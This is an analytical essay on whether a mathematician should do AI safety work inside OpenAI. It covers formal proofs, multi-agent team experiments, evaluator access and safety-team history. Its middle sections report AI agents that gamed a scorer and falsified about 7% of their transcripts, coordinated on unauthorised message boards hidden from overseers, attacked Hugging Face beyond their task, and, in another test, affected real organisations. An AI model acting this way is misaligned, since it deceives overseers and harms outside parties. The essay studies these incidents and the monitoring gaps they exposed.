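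Supporters can avoid part of the problem about biology by restricting the AI instead of modelling its victims. If a laboratory system can order only from a list of harmless substances, nobody needs a theory of infection to show that it is safe, provided the list is right and nobody can combine the substances into something worse. This approach, also used in the oxygen example, suits systems with a narrow job. It is much less helpful for a general assistant, which is useful because people can ask it for almost anything. A guarantee for one company's AI also doesn't restrain another company that doesn't want one. Formal guarantees are therefore most promising for particular machines and programs, and Tsimerman's wish for proofs about whole systems of agents is much harder to satisfy.

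### Proofs have become cheap

Until recently, the work needed to prove a program correct was also a serious obstacle. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took about 20 person-years.

AI has changed this very quickly. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes working with collaborators over two or three weeks to turn research mathematics into Lean. Formalising a well-known theorem on the equations of fluid flow took about 48 hours and produced 414,000 lines. A 145-page paper of his own took about 36 hours. In April he had not expected to be formalising his own articles by the end of the year.

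Resolution, a new AI safety organisation, has used the same methods for a theorem it needs for alignment research. The theorem is used to study how neural networks learn. Training reduces a network's loss, a measure of its errors. Researchers picture the loss as a landscape, where the height at each point is the loss for one setting of the weights. In a simple statistical model the lowest point is the bottom of a bowl, but in a neural network many settings are equally good, and together they form a shape with corners and crossings. For example, if a toy model multiplies two weights and the right answer is always zero, every setting in which either weight is zero is perfect, so the lowest points form two crossing lines.

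Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, showed how such shapes affect learning. When a statistician compares models using n examples, each model receives a penalty for complexity that grows roughly as λ log n. For a bowl, λ is half the number of weights, so it would be 1 for a model with two weights. For the crossing lines it is ½, so the toy model is simpler than its number of weights suggests. To find λ for more complicated shapes, Watanabe used resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that lets mathematicians replace a shape with corners and crossings with a smooth one in a controlled way.

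As Clark recounts, a Resolution researcher worked with AI agents on two plans for formalising Hironaka's theorem, a short one for people to read and a 112-page one that split the proof into small steps. One agent then managed others that did the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked progress. The work took about a week and an estimated $135,000 of computing, and produced about 600,000 lines of code. Resolution has since used the result to extend other parts of singular learning theory, and it hopes to find out how to shape what models learn.

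A better theory of learning could help with alignment. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a model can do well on its training examples and still act unsafely in a different setting. But Resolution's formalisation does not make any model safer by itself. Mathematicians had accepted Hironaka's theorem for decades, and Watanabe's theory describes an idealised kind of learning that differs from how labs train their models. The formalisation is mainly evidence that a safety group can now do mathematics that would previously have taken specialists years.

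Easily produced proofs also create a new problem, because they can arrive without an explanation that anyone has checked. In December an anonymous person sent two mathematicians about 4.5 million lines of Lean that prove versions of the theorem for number systems that Hironaka's proof does not cover. Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, report that the code compiled over several days. They posted a language model's explanations of the code, but had only glanced at them and could not promise that they were accurate. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but think that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

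This weakens part of Tsimerman's second premise. His own forecast that AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years weakens it further, because AI would then also be better at proving theorems about safety. People will still have to decide which theorem would make a system safer, whether the theorem's definitions capture what they care about, and whether its assumptions hold for the actual system. Mathematicians have practice at the first two tasks, but the third requires knowing how AI systems behave in use, which a number theorist has to learn from someone else.

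### How teams of AI agents behave

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. They gave the same job to either a single agent or a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, and the programmers could not message one another directly. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. On that budget a program can treat at most 14 patients and must miss at least half of the cases, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

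The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. The gap did not grow with capability in every task. In a second task, recommending news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the others. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller for most of the other models.

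Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have seen in emergencies when each bystander leaves it to someone else to help. Another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the job. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviors.

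That calculation is not conclusive. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently helped explain the gap only for Opus 4.7. The experiments with different team designs are better evidence, because the researchers changed the team and measured the result. Neither group chats nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any part of it.

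Mathematicians had already studied diffusion of responsibility. In a formal theory published in 2025, Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao define responsibility as diffuse when several agents could each have prevented an outcome. Their theory also supports giving one agent authority over the result. But Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the theory does not predict their own findings, because they instead measured whether an agent that steps in to prevent harm when working alone still does so when it has teammates.

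The usual way to verify a large system is to prove something about each part and then show that the guarantees still hold when the parts work together. A mathematician would also have trouble applying this method to teams of agents, because the agents in these experiments behaved differently once they were in a team. A useful theorem would need assumptions about how an agent's role changes its behaviour, and at present those can only come from experiments.

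### Does skill at proof transfer?

The machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni wrote on X that Tsimerman's move was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager," according to Rieger. The comparison is apt if proving theorems has as little to do with AI safety as playing football has to do with running a project. That is nearly true of the sepsis experiment. The researchers designed tasks, ran agents, read transcripts and did statistics, and nobody could have deduced in advance that Mythos Preview would have the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

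It is much less true of learning theory or of writing specifications. Tsimerman has also changed subjects throughout his career. He told Quanta Magazine that the "golden goose" is expertise from one area that nobody has yet used in another. His doctoral adviser, Peter Sarnak, says Tsimerman can learn anything. When Tsimerman was a graduate student, Sarnak gave him a problem from the area of mathematics he liked least, and he solved it and wrote his first paper with Sarnak on the result. But these moves were all within mathematics, where a proof settles who is right. His only work outside it was a two-month internship at the trading firm Jane Street and a part-time job at another investment firm, after which he decided he preferred the freedom of mathematical research.

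Other mathematicians have moved into AI safety, including Daniel Murfet, who worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic at the University of Melbourne and later took up statistical learning theory. According to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety non-profit. He is now a co-founder of Resolution. His case is encouraging, although he went into one of the most mathematical parts of the field and had begun learning the subject before he left academia.

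An earlier attempt to interest mathematicians in alignment is less encouraging. A commenter on the online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that around 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, described alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming one. The institute tried to divide the problem into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy, but later mostly gave up on finishing the work in time. This is one person's memory, and the institute had no large language models to test its ideas on. Still, the episode suggests that mathematicians can spend years on elegant questions without making AI safer, especially if they choose the questions on their own.

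Some of Tsimerman's skill probably transfers to AI safety. He is well equipped to turn a vague worry into a definition and to find the hidden assumption in someone else's argument, and he would do both better alongside people who run experiments. That is enough for the second premise, which requires only that he can contribute. The organisers of the University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a seminar programme in late 2025, found that many mathematicians wanted to help but had no clear way into the subject.

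### Which of this work needs a lab

Most of the mathematics needs only published knowledge. Anyone can work on the theory of smoothing, on singular learning theory, on specifications or on formal models of teams, and the essential papers and Lean are free. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists funded projects of this kind at universities, small companies and non-profits, including a benchmark for verifying software, work on verifying AI hardware and Murfet's research at Timaeus. Hemmadi reported that the institute Tsimerman co-founded in September also plans to develop reusable methods for measuring AI risks.

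Some of the work depends more on money than on being inside a lab. Resolution's week of formalisation cost $135,000, which is more than many mathematics departments could easily spend, but any group with the money could have tried it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of basic funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The aim is to bring rigorous alignment research closer to an even footing with the frontier labs. Groups outside the labs can also pay to run experiments on agent teams, as long as the models are on sale, and Srinivasan and colleagues have released their software so that others can run them.

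A lab's resources matter most for work on its own newest systems. Researchers need an internal model's weights to explain how it reaches its decisions, although they can develop their methods on open-weight models. Testing whether singular learning theory can improve the training of a frontier model requires changing how a lab trains one. Only a lab can study how thousands of its own agents behave before it releases the underlying model. *Aligning AI Teams* included a preview release of Mythos, and two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

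Most of the work Tsimerman is best qualified to do today is therefore work he could do from Toronto. The work that needs OpenAI is largely experimental, and he would start it as a beginner with an unusually strong mathematical background. He may have good reason to go somewhere to learn it, but then his choice of lab depends more on what OpenAI offers him than on the theorems he can already prove.

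## What a lab offers that outsiders lack

Access to internal material is the most concrete advantage a lab can offer a safety researcher. Tsimerman's claim that a lab is the best place for him is strongest if his research needs material he could get only by working at OpenAI.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the usual argument for giving outside auditors more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them see the model's weights and internal calculations. They can then compute how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, but gives the explanation after some extra training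 on examples that contain no weapons knowledge. This shows that the model already had the knowledge and that its refusal gave little protection.

Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see information beyond the model itself, such as its training data, its documentation and the lab's own test results. Labs did not yet run thousands of agents inside their own systems when the paper was written. Now that they do, auditors should also see records of what those agents do.

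### From published papers to internal records

| Access | A safety question that needs it | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and code | Does a proposed proof of safety rest on a false assumption? | Anyone |
| Queries to a released model | Does the model help someone who asks how to make a poison? | Anyone with an account |
| Queries with safeguards off and reasoning visible | What does the model plan before it acts, and what would it do if its filters failed? | Lab staff, some government testers and a few chosen evaluators |
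| Weights | Which part of the network produces a false answer when the model has the right one? | Anyone for open-weight models, lab staff for closed ones |
| Training data and checkpoints | When did a bad habit appear, and which examples taught it? | Anyone for a few fully open models, otherwise lab staff and, within limits, chosen evaluators |
| Experiments on training | Does a change in training remove the habit or only hide it? | Anyone on small models, lab staff on frontier models |
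| Records of internal use | What do agents do while they work for the lab itself? | Lab staff, and outside evaluators for the records a lab shares |

Queries alone can uncover serious problems if the tester can lift the usual restrictions. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute observed this itself and published a report in early August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment.

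Evaluators learn more if they can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. Labs usually hide the raw version from customers. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating labs gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each lab, and each lab approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. Some outsiders were using unreleased models months before Tsimerman's announcement, though only at the labs' discretion.

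To learn how a model came to behave as it does, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of its weights that a lab saves during training. The finished model's weights don't show this. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with checkpoints from before its release. But according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), many outside tests have come too late because they were run on the final checkpoint shortly before release. By then a misaligned model may already have tampered with its successor inside the company. Much of the danger also depends on how well the company supervises its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

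Outsiders can trace a habit back to the training data only for the small group of models whose makers publish that data and the training code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes these models, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, from models that are only open-weight, such as Kimi and DeepSeek. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, and none includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

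### Computing budgets and the open-weight lag

Even a researcher who has the data needs an experiment to show that certain examples caused a model's habit. The direct way is to train the model with and without those examples and compare the results. For a large model, this is far beyond a university's means. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development. That year Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, which was large for a university. At about $30,000 each, the chips would cost around $9 million. Lab budgets have grown steeply since then. Money for outside evaluation has grown too. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but that has to pay for staff as well as computing.

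A cluster like Princeton's can run Amazon's Ergo, the most capable American open-weight model, but training Ergo is much harder. The model has 1.1 trillion weights and uses about 55 billion of them for each token, or word fragment, that it processes. Stored at one byte per weight, it fits in the memory of 14 H100s. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations in training as six times the active weights times the number of tokens. If Ergo was trained on 20 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 300 of them would need about 21 months for one training run, and the comparison needs two runs.

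Most safety experiments cost much less, because researchers can train a small model or adjust a finished one. But a small model may behave differently from a large one, as the weaker and stronger Claude models did in the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues.

Outsiders are much better off on questions that need only the weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a capability index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177 days behind. The best open model's lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimates about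 4.4 months.

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

The figures also leave out internal models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab's staff use a new model for three months before its public release, a researcher with Kimi is about six months behind them instead of three. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, and the company's most capable model in mid-July was unreleased. Some internal models are never released, so the public lag doesn't show when outsiders will be able to study similar ones.

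A lag of three or six months does little harm to research on general methods. Someone developing a better way to find deception inside a network can use Kimi, whose score matches that of a leading closed model from September. But models with equal scores can behave differently. Kimi and a Claude model were trained on different data with different methods, so a finding about one is only a hypothesis about the other until someone with access to the other's weights checks it.

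### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, came mainly from a model that outsiders could not study. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The test's designers estimated that about 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could communicate. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype for internal use that the company did not intend to release.

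Tests of OpenAI's public products were unlikely to give much warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and the attack depended on many agents running at once inside the company's systems. But several OpenAI researchers later told investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Staff could therefore have studied the behaviour two months before the attack, while outsiders did not know it existed. This is the best evidence for Tsimerman's claim about labs, but it does not show whether safety staff could have acted on what they saw.

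OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in late July and August. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

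Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyse the material.

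This let the investigators reconstruct why the agents had acted as they did. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to produce the answers the test asked for. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, so they began a large joint effort to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group's research. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although all the cases the investigators noticed were small trials. In those cases, the agents said they were tampering with the records to deceive the scorer, not people.

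The three investigators learned this without working for OpenAI, though nobody could have learned it through a chat window. With more access, they also corrected their mistakes. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. Until that visit, the investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a stage in a project. It was the name of an agent, usually one coordinating the work of hundreds of others.

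### What the investigation left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period to be examined, which ended on 13 July. This period excluded the earlier message boards and a later stage in which agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The team also did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, or how it had arisen in training and what would correct it. The question about training is probably the most important for a safety researcher who wants to prevent the next incident.

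The team could not run the main model either, so they could not test whether it would behave differently in other circumstances. But OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and its own researchers could not use it. A safety researcher who joined OpenAI that August would have had the same problem. Employment makes access possible, but the company still decides what each employee can see.

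There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of the model lying to them but were not confident they would have detected one.

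Lab staff have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious as those four. Having the records did not guarantee that Anthropic would find the right ones, and preparing them for an outsider helped.

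OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published investigation. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the authors paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. They also knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

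LessWrong readers discussed these limits in the comments on the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One praised OpenAI for allowing the investigation but called the team far too small and its questions far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. A third pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when its first data was insufficient. The objection about goodwill is serious, but it applies more strongly to OpenAI's own staff, who depend on the company for their salaries as well as their data.

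### Outside evaluators who work in the labs

In the autumn both companies offered outsiders positions as embedded assessors, who work inside a lab with some of the access that employees have but are employed by another organisation. Such a position is the most direct alternative to what Tsimerman did.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who own no shares in it and do not depend on it financially. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, for the French technology site Clubic, that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot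 veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

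The terms differ between organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. The team will look at training, tests and the models' use inside OpenAI, and will study whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice such an attempt. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

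Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detail about a smaller project. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will have six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one internal model, and read raw chains of thought. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and some of OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

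Transluce controls the text of its report, but it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including those results. Under such terms, an assessor who had discovered the behaviour behind the July attack could have told the committee but could not have published results on the prototype mainly responsible for it. Outsiders know less about a lab's internal models than about any other part of its work, so this leaves a large gap in what the public will learn.

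Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the pilot because the organisations are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Both judgements are fair. OpenAI had previously given outsiders six days to investigate its most serious known incident, whereas Apollo's team will have four months.

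### How withheld evidence changed METR's view

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much can depend on evidence that only a few people see. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument before the new access began. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* relied entirely on the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

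Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

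Someone who reasoned correctly from the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and still can't check whether METR interpreted the examples correctly. If the risk is low mainly because the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance will disappear as models improve, and the quality of the monitoring will matter much more.

Deeper access did not solve this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that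 much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts could help most with such evidence, because they might notice an interpretation METR had missed, but they cannot see it.

As an OpenAI employee, Tsimerman may see evidence that an outside assessor such as METR will never see, but he will normally need the company's permission to publish it. When the public needs to know about a finding, an assessor with less access but a right to publish may be more useful than an employee.

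### The research that still needs a job at a lab

Outsiders can check a lab's claims about its own safety, and employees are poorly suited to do so because they depend on the company and often own shares in it. Outsiders can also investigate incidents if the lab shares its records. Work on interpretability methods and on most of Tsimerman's mathematics requires even less access.

Changing how a frontier model learns requires the lab's data, training methods and computers, and other people at the lab have to give up computing time for it. Suppose a researcher suspects that impossible tasks teach agents to cheat. To test this, the researcher has to remove such tasks from training, retrain the model, and check whether it cheats less or has only become better at hiding it. Transluce and Apollo describe their work at OpenAI as assessment, and neither mentions any power to change how the company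 trains its models.

Work on a lab's monitoring also suits an employee better. As long as the lab keeps producing new models, someone has to notice when the monitoring system misses a new kind of behaviour, rebuild the system, and watch what the agents do next. An assessor with a six-week pass can find weaknesses but will have left before anyone knows whether the repairs worked. Staff also come across things they were not looking for, whereas an outsider has to request records and would find it hard to request those of a message board unknown outside the lab. METR's team at Anthropic may partly overcome this, since its members can presumably look around more freely than visitors with a fixed list of questions.

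Public accounts of Tsimerman's job don't show whether he does this kind of work. Access is a weak reason for him to be at OpenAI if his job is to prove theorems about learning or study published models. But if he can run training experiments on OpenAI's newest models or study its agents while they work, he has access that no university could give him.

Tsimerman also had worse alternatives when he made his choice. On 23 July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced its embedded assessors, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack had not begun. By December he could have applied to METR or Apollo, but he would still have had to leave Toronto, and there are few places. Anthropic has given employee-like access to six people from METR, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. Because OpenAI gives outsiders less access than Anthropic gives METR, a researcher who wants to study OpenAI's models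 has more to gain from becoming an employee.

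## Whether safety researchers can change what a lab does

A safety researcher who finds a fault in a model still has to persuade others at the lab to act on it. Tsimerman's access to OpenAI's newest models is much more useful if they listen.

If Tsimerman showed that impossible tasks teach agents to cheat, OpenAI could fix the model by retraining it without those tasks. It could also delay the model's release until the cheating stops, or cancel the release. Or it could tell the public, so that customers know to check the agents' work. A research employee normally has some power to fix a model, but very little to stop its release or tell the public about the problem.

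Safety researchers fix models as part of their job, but they need computing time, which managers allocate, and help from the people who run the training. Executives decide whether to release a model, and researchers can only advise them. Researchers also need the company's permission to publish what they have seen inside it. A well-known researcher can threaten to resign. Tsimerman could make that threat only once, but more credibly than most, since he has a professorship to return to and reporters would want to know why he had gone back.

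### The pledge of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

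The pledge could mean very different amounts. If OpenAI had secured 100 chips by then, the team might have expected 20 of them for all four years, or the equivalent of five in each year. The pledge also covered only what the company had in July 2023, so once OpenAI had 1,000 chips, even 20 would be 2% of the total. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem, and the new team was its main effort but not the only team working on it.

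Even so, OpenAI fell far short. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who knew the team's work, who said it never received close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. One of these people said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, so OpenAI could have meant to supply most of it in the fourth year. But the company closed the team after ten months. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

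The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held up its more ambitious ideas. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, which left the team without the only member who had enough standing to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the trouble had begun before Altman's dismissal.

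Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. It did not answer Kahn's questions about the pledge. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They also said they would emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. That preference matters to a mathematician who hopes to contribute theory, although OpenAI may have changed its approach since.

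There was a reasonable case for the merger, since a researcher who works beside the people training the next model can correct that model sooner. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had brought the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them isolated. But the case for the merger does not explain why managers had refused the team computing power while it existed.

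### Reorganisations and departures, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor who had set up its Preparedness team to check models for catastrophic risks before release. The Information reported that he would work on reasoning instead. OpenAI's leaders told staff that this was a bigger role within research, but someone who had seen the announcement thought it looked much less prominent than his old one. Mądry's authority over those checks came with the post, which the company could give to someone else.

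Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left governance research at OpenAI in April, said that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, more powerful AI were still at the company by that August. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that people were "individually giving up" rather than staging a coordinated walkout. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". In October Miles Brundage resigned, and the AGI Readiness team he led closed. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

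Steven Adler, who had led safety research for product launches, left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports his criticism of the whole industry. He called the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble" and said no lab had a solution to alignment. Even if one lab wanted to be responsible, he wrote, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. If he is right, a researcher could win every argument inside OpenAI and still change little, because the company would be reluctant to fall behind.

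OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven members to other teams, as Platformer first reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Platformer says the team's purpose was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. If that was most of what it did, its closure is weaker evidence about technical safety work than the end of Superalignment, although OpenAI had also described the team's aim as safe and trustworthy AI. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The heads of ethics and safety also left that summer, as did several executives with no safety role. One person told Axios that the wider departures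 were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

Johannes Heidecke was the head of safety who left. In Wired, Zeff (2026), *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported on a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, now vice president of research and safety. Chen argued that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes critics who think a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. Both could be right, because researchers who help build a model can fix it more easily but have a harder time stopping it if their warnings go to the person responsible for finishing it.

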